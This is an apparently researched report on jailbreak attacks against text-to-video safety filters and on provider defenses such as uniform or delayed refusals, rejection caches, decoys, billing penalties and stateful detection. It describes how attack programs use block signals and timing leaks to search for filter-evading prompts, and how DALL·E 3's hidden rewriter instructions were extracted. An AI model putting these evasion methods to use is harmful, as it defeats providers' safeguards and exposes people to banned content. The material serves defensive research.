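The number of queries an attack uses doesn't show how often it works. The table below gives the attack success rates from five papers. One of them, *The Price of Consistency* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026), allows only one query to the target, but its attack supplies a picture as well as text. Chen and colleagues describe an attack that prepares its prompts in advance and doesn't revise them based on the service's responses.

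| Paper | Attack success rate | Test prompts | Judge | Most video queries per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Pika 1.5: 55.9%; Luma 1.0: 43.0%; Kling 1.0: 37.9%; Open-Sora 1.1: 67.1% | 700 | GPT-4o | 120 |
| Lee and colleagues | Luma Ray2: 77.2%; Hailuo T2V-01-Director: 84.1%; Veo 2: 78.2%; Kling 1.0: 78.6%; Sora 2: 68.6% | 220 | GPT-4o | 15 |
| Chen and colleagues | PixVerse V5: 52%; Hailuo 02: 60%; Kling 2.1 Master: 49%; Seedance 1.0 Pro: 45% | 700 | GPT-4o | no search |
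| Peng and colleagues | Veo 3.1: 69.6%; Sora 2: 60.4%; Seedance: 61.3%; Kling 1.0: 64.6% | 700 | GPT-5 | about 9 |
| Li and colleagues | Grok Imagine: 77.5%; Hailuo 2.3: 75.4%; Sora 2: 62.1% | 280 | Qwen3-VL-30B | 1 |

Liu and colleagues also had people judge the videos, with similar results: 57.6% for Pika, 46.7% for Luma, 36.1% for Kling and 68.7% for Open-Sora.

It would be tempting to conclude that SceneSplit is twice as effective as the earlier attack, because it scored 78.6% on Kling 1.0 and the earlier one scored 37.9%. But none of the four later papers ran the attack by Liu and colleagues for comparison. Three of the papers did test SceneSplit on Sora 2, and they got quite different results:

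| Who tested SceneSplit on Sora 2 | All categories tested | The 11 categories that all three tested |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 68.6% | 68.6% |
| Li and colleagues | 58.2% | 59.1% |
| Peng and colleagues | 52.3% | 61.1% |

All three took their prompts from the same benchmark, T2VSafetyBench, but Lee and colleagues left out three of its 14 categories, including public figures and copyright. SceneSplit works less well on those two because it tends to lose the features that make a person or character recognizable. The last column, recalculated from the results for each category, corrects for this difference and reduces the gap between the highest and lowest rates from 16 points to less than 10. Chance could explain part of the remaining gap, since a rate of 68.6% from 220 prompts has a margin of error of about 6 points.

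The copyright results are harder to reconcile. SceneSplit succeeded with 75% of copyright prompts on Sora 2 according to Li and colleagues, but with 10% according to Peng and colleagues. The two teams' judges may have applied different standards, or OpenAI may have changed its filters between the tests.

The papers also define an unsafe video differently. Lee and colleagues had GPT-4o score each video from 0 to 100 and counted a score of 60 or more as a successful attack. Chen and colleagues checked a frame every half second, or about ten frames per five-second clip, and counted the whole video as unsafe if any one frame was. If the judge wrongly flagged 2% of harmless frames, independently of one another, it would classify about 18% of harmless videos as unsafe. The real effect is probably smaller because neighboring frames look alike, but the single-frame rule will still tend to produce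 higher attack success rates.

A high success rate doesn't necessarily mean the attack achieved much. When Chen and colleagues sent unsafe prompts without disguising them, 28% to 35% produced unsafe videos. Liu and colleagues' attack improved on the benchmark's own prompts by 8 to 11 points. Some of those prompts already included older attack techniques, so the improvement over plain requests may have been larger.

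Many of the tested systems are now out of date. OpenAI has closed Sora 2. Google has moved from Veo 2 to Veo 3.1 and has since released Gemini Omni. Luma, Kling, Hailuo and Seedance all have newer versions than the oldest ones in the table. Chen and colleagues warn that even a version that is still available may now have different filters. The rates are mainly evidence that these filters had serious gaps when the researchers tested them.

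### Passing the filter is only half of the attack

A program that learned only from blocks could simply drift toward harmless prompts. These would pass every time, giving a bypass rate of 100% and an attack success rate of 0%. The two rates are related as follows:

attack success rate = bypass rate × share of delivered videos that are unsafe

Li and colleagues measured how often their attack passed filters and how often it succeeded. The attack prepares several candidates, each with a picture and a text, and chooses one according to whether it passes two local filters and how well it preserves the harmful request. Both the picture and the text passed in 53% of cases with one candidate and in 85% with five, because the program had more to choose from. But the attack success rate fell from 74% with three candidates to 67% with five. Li and colleagues think the larger selection favored candidates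 too heavily disguised to produce a harmful video.

These percentages don't fit directly into the formula above. The bypass rate comes from the local filters, while Li and colleagues measured attack success on the open-source model Wan2.2, apparently without a filter in front of it. To estimate the result for a system with both, suppose that passing the filters and producing an unsafe video are independent. With five candidates, the attack would then succeed in

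0.85 × 0.67 ≈ 57%

of cases. With three candidates, it would do better than that only if more than 77% passed the filters. So extra candidates could still pay off against a strict filter, even though they make the videos less harmful.

An attacker's success also depends on what the model can generate. Peng and colleagues succeeded with 86% of violent prompts on Sora 2, but with only 16% of prompts about public figures and 14% about copyright. They suggest that the last two are harder because the model has to produce a recognizable face or logo after the prompt has passed the filter. This is plausible, but OpenAI also had special rules against videos of real people, so stricter filters may explain part of the difference.

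An attacker learns more from a delivered video than from a block. SceneSplit analyzes a harmless video to decide what to change next. After a block, it has no video to analyze, so it chooses the change at random.

### Attacks that don't need the target's answers

An attacker can also skip the search by reusing prompts that have worked before, which Yang and colleagues discuss for image generators. Reusing a prompt saves money and makes the attacker harder to detect, but the prompt may not work a second time. The attacker needs no block signal to reuse a prompt, although whoever found it probably needed one.

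Other attacks on image generators prepare new prompts without querying the target. Ring-A-Bell, which Tsai and colleagues published in 2023, searches for prompts offline. The Divide-and-Conquer Attack (DACA), from the same year, uses language models to rewrite a prompt. Neither transferred well to video. In tests by Peng and colleagues, DACA succeeded 17% to 21% of the time on the four commercial services, while the benchmark's own prompts succeeded 33% to 39% of the time. Chen and colleagues found that Ring-A-Bell did worse than undisguised prompts on all four services they tested, and that DACA did better only on PixVerse, by one point.

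Among attacks that use no feedback, those designed for video do much better. Chen and colleagues reached success rates of 45% to 60% with prompts prepared in advance. Li and colleagues reached 62% to 78% with a single query, although their attack had the advantage of a picture. Neither result depended on the service's response.

Local filters can partly replace the missing feedback, because different filters often make the same mistakes. Li and colleagues chose their candidates with an image filter and a text filter, then tested them against three other safety models. Between 73% and 83% of the candidates passed. These models are freely available, so the test doesn't measure how often the candidates would pass a commercial service's filters.

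### How much the signal itself contributes

None of these papers compares the same attack with and without the block signal while keeping everything else the same, so none measures how much the signal alone helps an attacker. But several of their experiments come close enough to give a rough idea.

Lee and colleagues compared different ways of using up to five attempts on Veo 2:

| Method | Attack success rate |
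|---|---|
| one attempt | 42.7% |
| up to five attempts, each starting afresh | 46.4% |
| up to five attempts with feedback, but a random choice of what to change | 54.5% |
| up to five attempts with feedback, and a choice based on the last video | 60.9% |

Trying again without feedback barely helped. If each attempt had an independent 42.7% chance of success, at least one of five would have succeeded for 94% of prompts, so most prompts that failed once must have kept failing. Feedback raised the success rate 14.5 points above that of blind retries. Of these, 6.4 came from analyzing the last video to choose what to change. The other 8.1 came from several things, including knowing that a prompt was blocked, knowing how harmful the last video was, and keeping the parts of the prompt that didn't need changing, so the block signal probably contributed less than 8.1 points. Even that estimate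 is uncertain, because 8.1 points is only about 18 of the 220 prompts in the sample.

When Peng and colleagues removed the step that checks videos during the search, the attack still succeeded 60.4% of the time on Veo 3.1, down from 69.6%, and the average number of video queries rose from 2.46 to 5.28. This step checks both whether a filter blocked the prompt and what the video shows, so the 9.2-point drop reflects the loss of both kinds of information.

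Lee and colleagues also tested SceneSplit on LTX-Video, an open-source model without a safety filter. The attack success rate was 82.3%, compared with 41.3% for the benchmark's own prompts, and blocks can't have contributed to this improvement because there weren't any. But when Li and colleagues ran SceneSplit on LTX-Video, it did worse than the benchmark's prompts (49.4% compared with 59.4%), so the size of the effect is still very uncertain.

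The first version of the attack by Liu and colleagues contains another clue. It gives a blocked prompt a penalty of λ. A prompt that passes instead gets a penalty of 1 − s, where s is the similarity between the original request and a caption of the video. The average similarity on Open-Sora was about 0.27, so a typical video costs

1 − 0.27 = 0.73

If λ is less than 0.73, a block gets a better score than a typical video, and the search should move toward prompts that the filter blocks. Liu and colleagues tried weights from about 0.4 to 1.6. The success rate was higher with larger weights, as expected, but it stayed between 60% and 70%. Either the program didn't follow the published formula exactly, or it depended very little on the penalty. The second explanation is quite plausible, because the language model that wrote the prompts already had instructions to avoid the filter.

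A corrupted signal might do more damage than a missing one. In the later version of the attack, one false block among six prompts adds 0.5 to the average score. The average similarity between requests and videos differs by only a few hundredths from one attack to another, so a single false block could easily hide a real improvement. Suppose that 3% of unblocked requests fail because of server faults, and the program counts these as blocks. If none of the six prompts would otherwise be blocked, the chance of at least one false block in a round is

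1 − 0.97⁶ ≈ 17%

About one round in six would then give a misleading score. The program could correct many of these errors by resending failed prompts, but this would use more queries.

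## Making the block signal less informative, and the cost to users

A provider can't hide everything about a block, because a user who requests a video and doesn't get one knows that something went wrong. But it can hide where the filter acted and what kind of content it found. By returning a substitute video, it can even hide that a filter acted at all. All of these measures also take information away from honest users:

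| Measure | What it hides | What can still leak | Main cost to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| One message for all blocks | the stage and the category | the block itself, and the stage through the response time | guessing what to change |
| Delayed refusals | the stage | the block itself | longer waits |
| A memory of rejected prompts | differences between repeated attempts | the first response to each new wording | no second chance after a false block |
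| Removal of internal details | rewritten prompts and internal error messages | the response time and the video | no way to see how the service changed a prompt |
| Decoys | the block itself | a mismatch between prompt and video | a wrong video with no explanation |

### One message for every block

Luma's single code, content_moderated, comes close to a uniform message. With the invented rates used earlier, leaving out the stage and the category removes about 4.4 bits of information per blocked request. Users can still tell whether a request was blocked. The attack program by Liu and colleagues uses only that information, so a uniform message wouldn't have affected its search.

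The rest of the response has to be uniform too, since Luma's explanatory text sometimes gives the stage away again.

Honest users lose more, because someone who submits a prompt with a reference picture can't tell which of the two to change. They may have to use trial and error, like the Veo user whose historical scene kept failing. These attempts take time and may count toward a daily limit, and a service that penalizes repeated violations may mistake them for an attack.

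A provider could go further and report blocks as ordinary failures. In the earlier example of 10,000 requests, 800 were blocked and 276 failed for ordinary reasons. If every app automatically retried each failure once, the service would process 1,076 extra requests, and 800 of them would be pointless if the filter always gave the same result for the same prompt. Reporting blocks this way would therefore cost the provider money and confuse its customers.

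### What developers can tell their customers

Google and Runway have different policies on explaining blocks. Google Cloud publishes the list of categories behind its support codes, so anyone who receives a code can look it up. In its sample error message, Google also asks developers to send feedback if they think the block was a mistake. A code presumably makes such a complaint easier to investigate.

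Runway gives developers detailed codes but advises against showing them to users. Its stated reason is accuracy rather than secrecy, because the last part of a code may identify the wrong input. A user wrongly told that the text caused the problem might spend an hour rewriting the prompt instead of changing the image.

Neither policy hides much from an attacker who can open a developer account. Runway's advice mainly affects people who use other companies' apps, and most of them have no interest in attacking the filters. A developer could follow the advice and still help these users by explaining that content moderation stopped the request and that the problem may be in the text or the picture. The customer would then know that the app isn't broken.

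The category matters most when rewording the prompt won't help. If the toy maker whose account lacked permission to show children saw only a general refusal, it might keep rewriting its advertisement prompt when it needed to apply for access.

### Delaying refusals

Even if every refusal uses the same message, the response time is still a clue to which stage blocked the prompt. Villa and colleagues point out that if the system adds a random delay to every refusal to hide this clue, an attacker can defeat the delay by repeating the request.

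Suppose that an input block takes 1 second and an output block takes 68 seconds, as in the earlier example, and that the service adds a random delay of up to 120 seconds. A refusal that arrives before 68 seconds must come from the input filter. Each input block has a 56% chance of arriving that early, so if the input filter blocks a prompt, sending it five times has a 98% chance of revealing which filter blocked it. The random delay also leaves the average times for input and output blocks 67 seconds apart.

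Villa and colleagues instead propose making refusals take as long as successes. The provider fits a probability distribution to the response times of successful requests. When a filter blocks a prompt, the system draws a random time from this distribution, say 71 seconds, and holds the refusal until 71 seconds after the request. If the attacker repeats the prompt, the average response time approaches that of successful requests, so it no longer shows that the filter acted early.

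To find out whether this was feasible, the researchers fitted curves to the successful response times they had measured:

| System | Best-fitting distribution | Largest gap (D) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 2 | log-normal | 0.0629 | 0.894 |
| DALL·E 3 through the API | gamma | 0.0447 | 0.190 |
| DALL·E 3 through ChatGPT | gamma | 0.0626 | 0.108 |

D, from the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, is the largest gap between the share of responses that had arrived by a given time and the share the curve predicts. A D of 0.06 means the two never differ by more than 6 percentage points. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if the response times followed the curve. None of the three p-values is low enough to reject the fit at the usual 5% threshold.

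A gamma distribution makes sense for DALL·E 3 because it can describe the total time of several random steps in a row, such as revising a prompt and then generating an image.

The p-values make the fits look somewhat better than they are. DALL·E 2 has the highest p-value despite having the largest gap (D) between curve and data, because the test is less sensitive with fewer measurements. D and p imply about 80 response times for DALL·E 2, 590 for DALL·E 3's API and 370 for ChatGPT. The researchers also appear to have fitted each curve to the same measurements they tested it on, which would raise the p-values.

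Still, gaps this small wouldn't help an attacker much. Suppose that input blocks follow the fitted curve, output blocks follow the real response times, and both are equally common. With a gap of 0.06, an attacker who used a single time cutoff to tell them apart would be right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Many repetitions could reveal the difference, but a provider could avoid this by drawing delays from its recent response times instead of from a curve.

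Villa and colleagues expect the method to make refusals statistically indistinguishable from successes, but they tested only whether the curves fit. They didn't build the delays into a working service or try to attack one that used them.

If a service delayed every block, an attacker could again learn which stage blocked a request by repeating it. An output block already takes about as long as a success. If the time the system draws has passed when the filter acts, the refusal goes out immediately, and otherwise it waits. An output block would therefore always take the longer of two times, so about 75% of output blocks would be slower than the typical success, compared with 50% of input blocks. The solution is to delay only the blocks that happen before generation.

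Video services would also have to match the delay to the clip's length and resolution and to how busy the service is. Some services report progress while the user waits. One blocked Sora 2 job stopped at 0%, which suggests an early block even if the refusal arrives late. A service that delayed its refusals would have to remove the progress reports or fake them.

Another way to hide response times is to aim for a fixed delay. *Mirage* (2026), which protects language models from a different timing leak, sets its target delay from the 97th percentile of slow responses plus a safety margin. This prevented the leak across a range of settings, which affected only the length of the added delay. For video, a target near the slowest response times could make users wait several minutes for every refusal.

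Delaying a refusal costs the provider very little, because waiting uses almost no computing power, but it takes up users' time. In the earlier example, someone who needs three attempts to fix an innocent prompt would spend over three minutes waiting for refusals, instead of three seconds. Delays slow attackers down too, but a program can wait for many requests at once.

### Remembering rejected prompts

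A *rejection cache* is a temporary list of prompts that the filters have blocked. Villa and colleagues suggest checking it before running any other filter. If an identical prompt arrives before the entry expires, the service refuses it immediately.

The cache would have disrupted the paper's own timing experiment on DALL·E 2, which relied on repeated requests. After the first rejection, every later response time would have reflected the speed of the cache. But the first response to each word would still have come from the filters, so comparing first responses across many words might have worked.

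A cache also stops people from repeating a borderline prompt until it passes. If a filter blocks a prompt on 60% of attempts, someone who sends it five times has a 92% chance of getting it through at least once. With a cache, the chance is 40%, because if the first attempt is blocked, every repeat is blocked too until the cache entry expires.

This hinders honest users just as much when the filter wrongly blocks their prompts. Villa and colleagues include an expiry time to limit that harm. Its length is a compromise, because entries that last an hour give a persistent attacker up to 24 fresh attempts a day, while entries that last a day make every false block last a day too.

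Attack programs usually reword a prompt after it fails, and an exact-match cache won't match the new version. The cache is therefore much better at preventing repeated measurements of the same prompt than at stopping a search for one that gets past the filter.

For video, the provider also has to decide whether to cache output blocks and refuse a prompt if its video was blocked before. This would save the compute needed to generate another video that the filter might reject. But the same prompt can produce a different video next time, so the provider would sometimes refuse a prompt because one video was blocked, even though another might pass.

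A cache shared by all users can create a new leak, because an unusually fast refusal could show that someone else recently tried the same prompt. Villa and colleagues cite 2023 research by Debenedetti and colleagues that found privacy leaks between users in systems that store past queries to detect attacks. Separate caches for each account would prevent this, but an attacker could then start again with a new account. Applying the matched delays to cached refusals would hide their speed without splitting the cache.

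### Removing internal details

Information can also leak through parts of the response that users never see. The traffic between ChatGPT and the browser included DALL·E 3's internal error messages and showed whether a rejection came before or after the image stage. Villa and colleagues recommend sending the browser only what the page needs to work. Users lose nothing from this change, since the website never displayed the information.

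Deciding whether to show rewritten prompts is more difficult, because users may want to see them but they also reveal a lot about the system. Villa and colleagues got DALL·E 3 to include the rewriter's instructions in a revised prompt, among them a rule against depicting politicians. They therefore recommend that services stop returning rewritten prompts.

Even if a chat system hides the revised prompt on the screen, the language model that wrote it still has it in its context, the record of the conversation that it works from, and a user may be able to get the model to repeat it. Villa and colleagues propose a method called post-facto redaction. After the language model writes the revised prompt and the image model uses it, the system replaces it in the context with the word "REDACTED", so the language model no longer has access to the text and can't reveal it.

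This makes it harder to edit an image step by step, so the system can restore the old prompt when the user asks for a variation. The language model has the old prompt only while it writes the new one, and the system removes it before the model replies to the user. The same approach might suit video services that let people edit by conversation, such as Gemini Omni, if they use a language model in this way.

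Hiding the rewritten prompt can keep users from knowing that their request was changed. DALL·E 3's API returned the revised text. Without it, a developer who got a milder picture than expected couldn't tell whether the rewriter had changed the request or the image model had rendered it inaccurately.

A company can also reveal information by running two models with different filters, as OpenAI did with DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3. To prevent this, Villa and colleagues suggest giving every model the same filters, even if an older model has to run extra software. But an attacker could then use the cheapest model to study the filters of the most expensive one.

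The last of the six countermeasures is to translate prompts into a language that the filters handle well. This closes a gap in the filters but doesn't hide anything about them.

### Returning a decoy

A *decoy* is a harmless response, meant to look like a real answer, that the service sends instead of a refusal. Decoys are popular in research on language models because many attack programs use a second model to check whether each attempt succeeded. If that model wrongly classifies a decoy as a success, the program may stop searching or base later attempts on the false result.

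Soosahabi and Namsani (2026), in *Analyzing Defensive Misdirection Against Model-Guided Automated Attacks on Agentic AI Systems*, calculated how much this could help. Suppose that every attack prompt would work if the filter missed it, that the filter misses 5% of them, and that the attacker's judge recognizes 97% of real successes. Each attempt then has a chance of 0.05 × 0.97, or 4.85%, of producing a success that the judge recognizes. If attempts are independent and the service simply refuses blocked prompts, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is

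1 − (1 − 0.0485)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99%

Now suppose that the service sends decoys instead, and that 71% of them fool the judge. Most apparent successes will be decoys. The share that is real is

0.0485 / (0.0485 + 0.95 × 0.71) ≈ 6.7%

An attacker who has time to check only one apparent success by hand therefore has at most a 6.7% chance of finding a real one, no matter how many prompts the program tries. Checking five raises the limit to 29%.

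An attacker can also use a stricter judge. The strictest combination of judges that Soosahabi and Namsani tried passed only 8% of decoys but also missed 18% of real successes. The attacker's limit rose to 35% with one check and 88% with five. Decoys therefore work well only if checking an apparent success takes a lot of time or money.

The researchers then tested decoys against three attack programs. Each program had 50 harmful goals and attacked two language models, one of which was a version of Llama 3 with its refusals suppressed. A separate safety model checked the responses and triggered either a refusal or a decoy:

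| Attack program | Model | Success rate with refusals | Success rate with decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTFuzz | Vicuna | 20% | 0% |
| GPTFuzz | modified Llama 3 | 20% | 2% |
| PAIR | Vicuna | 10% | 0% |
| PAIR | modified Llama 3 | 10% | 0% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | Vicuna | 6% | 0% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | modified Llama 3 | 16% | 0% |

With decoys, GPTFuzz stopped after about 7 attempts on Vicuna instead of 38, usually because it had counted a decoy as a success.

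When Soosahabi and Namsani warned PAIR's judge about decoys and made the program confirm each success, PAIR succeeded with 2 of 50 goals, compared with 5 of 50 when the service used refusals. The difference could easily be chance. The decoys still fooled the warned judge in 35 of 50 cases.

Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak*, tested a similar system called ProAct on six language models. Whenever the model refuses a request, ProAct writes a decoy and revises it until it fools its own judge. Attack success rates fell below 5% in 48 of 96 combinations of model, attack and test set, though 18 of those were already below 5% without ProAct. ProAct was much less effective against X-Teaming, an attack that develops over several turns of conversation and still succeeded about 80% of the time in the worst cases.

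Decoys can also waste an attacker's time without looking like a full success. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HoneyTrap*, combined vague replies with misleading ones in conversations of 3 to 10 turns. They reported that attack success was about 69% lower on average than with other defenses, and that their measure of the resources attackers used rose by 149%.

All three studies tested language models, and their results probably apply only partly to video. A text decoy works because instructions can look dangerous and still be useless. In a video, the harm is usually in what the viewer sees, so a decoy convincing enough to fool the attacker's judge, such as realistic gore, would itself break the rules. Instructional videos are an exception, since they could show steps that don't work.

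A video service could send a harmless clip instead of a block notice. *Metaphor-based Jailbreak Attacks on Text-to-Image Models* (2025) reports that users of image generators already can't tell a normal image from a sanitized one. But that paper counts an attack as successful only if the image also matches the original request closely enough, so a harmless clip wouldn't end an automated attack's search for a working prompt. It could still lead the attack program to make a blocked prompt more explicit, as if it had been too vague, and the filter would then be more likely to catch it. No published study appears to have tested this on video.

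Generating video decoys also takes a lot of compute. In the earlier example, the model made 80 videos for 100 requests. A fresh decoy for each of the 28 blocked requests would bring the total to 108, or 35% more. Reusing old clips would take less compute, but anyone who received the same one twice would recognize it. Users could also identify decoys from their bills if the service didn't charge for them, but charging would make customers pay for videos they didn't ask for.

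Many of those customers may have done nothing wrong, because decoys go to everyone the filter would have blocked. In the earlier estimates based on OpenAI's figures for violence, between 20% and 61% of blocks affected requests that followed the rules. Someone who gets a decoy in place of a permitted battle scene will probably conclude that the model is bad at following prompts. They also won't know there is a decision to appeal.

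The studies don't measure this harm. Zhao and colleagues found that ProAct didn't reduce the models' scores on a test of following instructions, but the test uses ordinary requests that models would rarely refuse anyway. Soosahabi and Namsani acknowledge that they didn't study the effects on honest users, and that clear refusals may sometimes be necessary. They think decoys may be better suited to systems in which AI agents deal with each other and there is no human user to confuse.

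Decoys also carry a safety risk. When Soosahabi and Namsani simply asked the modified Llama 3 to write misleading answers, some of the answers were harmful. Their main method avoids this by shuffling the words of the request before the model expands them into a text. A video service that used a model to make decoys would need to check those too.

### What outside auditors need

Researchers can measure a filter's mistakes only if they can tell when it has acted. Lai and colleagues could count 5,266 refusals by Sora 2 because the service didn't disguise them as successes. If it had sent decoy videos, they would have recorded no refusals, and the decoys might have made Sora 2 look bad at predicting accidents. Decoys would also have prevented Cheng and colleagues from measuring false blocks by image generators.

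Auditors may also want to know whether a service treats people equally. *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues, 2025) discusses ways to audit how chatbots moderate election-related content across languages and interfaces. A similar audit of video services could compare refusal rates for the same request in English and Hindi. Uniform messages would still allow this comparison, as long as they distinguished blocks from technical faults. But they wouldn't show whether a difference in refusal rates came from the filter that reads the prompt or the one that checks the video, so the audit would give the provider less guidance on what to fix.

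Villa and colleagues recommend hiding response times and rewritten prompts, but they also criticize companies for keeping their filters secret, because outside researchers then can't give the companies useful advice.

A provider could reduce the conflict by giving auditors private access to its records, including the stage, category and reason for each block, regardless of what the public response reveals. The European Union offers a partial precedent, having designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under its Digital Services Act on August 31, 2026. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that ChatGPT's search function must now undergo independent audits and that OpenAI must provide access to data. Those duties concern search, so they don't give auditors access to the filters of a video service.

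## Limiting repeated probing and relying less on secrecy

A provider can also leave the block signal visible but make it less useful to an attacker. It can charge for blocked requests, watch for people who keep sending variations of the same request, or add a second check that no one can pass just by rewording the prompt. These measures don't require hiding how the service responds, so honest users can still get a clear refusal.

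### Who pays for a blocked request

Runway charges as much for a blocked request as for a successful one, according to its 2026 developer policy, *Content Moderation*. In the November 2025 version, Runway still refunded credits for blocked requests but warned that this could change. Under both versions, Runway suspends accounts that make too many blocked requests.

Several other video services don't charge for blocked generations. Luma deducts credits when a job starts but, as Manoila explains, returns them automatically if the job fails, including after a moderation block. LTX's *Why was my generation blocked?* and Kaiber's *Why was my generation blocked due to content moderation* also promise automatic refunds.

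xAI is stricter. According to xAI's *Pricing*, last updated in October 2026, the company still charges for the generation if its system decides that a request violated the usage guidelines. Its Grok Imagine 1.5 video model costs $0.14 per second at 720p, so an eight-second clip that the customer never sees would cost $1.12. For violations caught before generation, xAI charges a fee of $0.05, but only in its Responses API, which seems to be meant for language models. It doesn't specify what an early block costs in the video API.

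If a video service charged less for early blocks, the bill would reveal them. A developer who paid $0.05 instead of $1.12 would know that the model hadn't made a video, even if the message and the response time didn't show it. Charging full price for early blocks, as Runway does, prevents this, but customers then pay for videos that were never made. In *Credits charged for pre-compute moderation blocks?*, a Sora user objected to losing credits to refusals that came back almost immediately. It's unclear from the thread whether OpenAI intended the charge.

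Google's policy is less clear. The developer who asked about response codes in *Veo 3.1 Fast* also asked whether Google bills for blocked requests, having found no clear answer in the documentation. Google doesn't bill for the audio failures described earlier, but they can still count toward a daily limit. This left few attempts to spare for the user with the historical scene, who normally needed five clips a day for an episode, according to *Veo 3.1 audio-safety false positives are burning a huge share*. unmarco reported the same problem with Veo 2 in *Harmless prompt blocked for safety, still counted against quota*, after it blocked a prompt for a slow pan across some old shop fronts three times.

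In May 2026, Google changed its Gemini app so that only successful requests count toward a user's quota (Shrivastava, 2026, *Google fixes Gemini Omni bug, stops charging users for failed requests*). Google's explanation referred to system errors, so it isn't clear whether safety blocks also count as failures. The same month, a user complained in *Omni Flash video generation is currently not usable* that Google was charging credits for harmless artistic requests it had blocked.

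Charging for blocked requests is hardest on users who don't know that a filter acted. In *Something Went Wrong, and credits were deducted*, dani_ji (2026) described losing credits on several failed Veo 3.1 jobs in Adobe's Firefly app, which gave no reason beyond the words in the title. Adobe investigated and found that the picture supplied with the request included a minor. A specific message after the first failure would have spared the user the later ones. In May, a reply to *I tried to create an AI video* (oroslas, 2026) said that Firefly returns the credits when a generation fails with an error, so either the policy had changed or the refunds didn't always work.

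### What a block costs an attacker

Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that counting an attacker's queries isn't enough, because blocked queries can cost much more than others. They write the cost of an attack as

cost = Q_total × c₀ + Q_flagged × c_flagged

Here Q_total is the number of queries, Q_flagged is the number that the filter blocks, c₀ is the ordinary cost of a query, and c_flagged is the extra cost of each blocked query.

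A refund makes c_flagged negative, because the attacker gets the price of the query back. Suppose that an attack program sends 120 requests at $1 each and the filters block half of them. Suppose also that a suspended account costs $20 to replace, and that the provider suspends an account after 10 blocks. (All of these numbers except the 120, the maximum in the attack by Liu and colleagues, are invented.)

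| Policy | Extra cost per block | Cost of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Refund | −$1 | $60 |
| Same price as a success | $0 | $120 |
| Same price, plus suspension after 10 blocks | $2 | $240 |

The attack is four times as expensive under the strictest policy as under the most generous one. That would matter to someone attacking hundreds of prompts, but probably not to someone who wants a single video. The attack by Peng and colleagues needed fewer than three video queries per prompt on average, so it might never reach the suspension limit.

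Attackers can also avoid penalties by testing prompts on their own filter first, so that they send fewer requests that the service blocks. Runway recommends much the same thing to honest developers, who can add their own moderation before calling its API to avoid suspension.

Debenedetti and colleagues measured how often existing attacks on image classifiers get blocked. These attacks change a picture so slightly that a person would barely notice, until the classifier gives it a different label. In their main test, a security filter would have flagged at least half of every attack's queries. It would have flagged 244 of the 328 queries made by RayS, the attack that used the fewest queries, and 3,843 of the 4,555 made by the older Boundary attack.

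The "eggs" in the title come from a puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall. In a 100-floor building, halving the range each time takes at most 7 drops but can break several eggs. Going up one floor at a time breaks only one egg but can take 100 drops. Broken eggs stand for blocked queries, and the researchers redesigned several attacks so that they trigger fewer blocked queries but need more queries that pass.

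The new versions reduced blocked queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. For RayS, blocked queries fell by a factor of 2.1 to 2.5, while unblocked queries rose by a factor of 2.1 to 3.4. Applying the midpoints of these ranges to the 328 queries gives about 106 blocked and 231 unblocked, so the total hardly changes. The redesigned RayS also worked against a commercial filter for sexual images, where it reduced blocked queries by a factor of 2.2. A provider therefore can't assume that future attacks will trigger its filters as often as current ones do.

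Other attacks needed many more unblocked queries for the same benefit. A redesigned version of HopSkipJump reduced blocked queries by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8, but needed 350 to 1,400 times as many unblocked ones. Debenedetti and colleagues estimate that this makes sense only if a blocked query costs the attacker about 1,000 times as much as an unblocked one. That is conceivable for uploading photos to a social network, where an unblocked query costs almost nothing. But if each unblocked query produces a $1 video, a blocked one would have to cost about $1,000, which is presumably far more than the price of a new account.

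### Suspending the right accounts

Runway doesn't publish how many blocked requests are too many, or whether it looks at their number or their share of all requests. An app that sends 100,000 requests a month and has 1% of them blocked has 1,000 blocked requests, while an attacker who sends 100 and has half of them blocked has only 50. A limit based on the number would therefore affect the app first. A limit based on the share would affect the attacker, but also a small studio whose prompts for a war film are often blocked.

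Since Runway suspends the developer's account, one user who keeps submitting blocked prompts could cut off everyone else who uses the same app. Developers can appeal by email, so a mistaken suspension can be reversed.

Because some blocks are mistakes, honest users will face these penalties too. A provider could reduce the harm by allowing each account a few free blocks a day. With three free blocks, the Veo user's failed scene would have cost nothing, while a program blocked 60 times in a day would have paid for 57.

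### Recognizing a series of related requests

Penalties for blocks treat every blocked request alike. A system can instead remember recent requests and look for signs that someone is searching for a gap in the filter. Security researchers call this *stateful detection* because the system keeps a record (a state) from one query to the next, whereas an ordinary filter judges each query on its own.

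*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) is such a system for image classifiers. It relies on a weakness in attacks that change a picture very slightly. The final picture has to look almost the same as the original, so the attacker has to send a series of nearly identical pictures, which ordinary users rarely do.

Blacklight gives each picture a fingerprint, a small set of hashes, because comparing every new picture with millions of old ones pixel by pixel would take too long. A hash is a short string calculated from a piece of data, and the data can't easily be worked out from it. Blacklight calculates the hashes from many parts of the picture, so a small change affects only some of the hashes. It then looks them up in a table of earlier fingerprints. If the new picture shares more than a set number of hashes with any earlier one, Blacklight treats it as part of an attack.

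Blacklight detected most attacks after 2 to 6 queries, although they normally needed thousands. It detected the Boundary attack later, after fewer than 40 queries on average. When Blacklight rejected every query it detected, no attack succeeded. With an earlier stateful defense, 78% to 100% of attacks still succeeded, mainly because that defense detected fewer than 2% of the queries in an attack.

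Li and colleagues assume that attackers have many accounts and switch to another when one is banned. Blacklight therefore rejects suspicious queries rather than relying on bans. This works only if the provider compares requests across accounts. If it checked each account separately, someone with 40 accounts could spread 120 requests across them, sending only 3 from each.

### Why video prompts are harder

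Li and colleagues tested only images and left text to future work. The first problem in applying the idea to video prompts is measuring similarity. Two prompts can describe the same scene without sharing many words, so hashes of the text would miss most rewording. A provider could instead compare embeddings, which represent meaning. But honest users also send series of similar prompts, because people normally revise their prompts when using a video service. Someone making the lighthouse video might ask for a darker sky, then a closer camera, then bigger waves.

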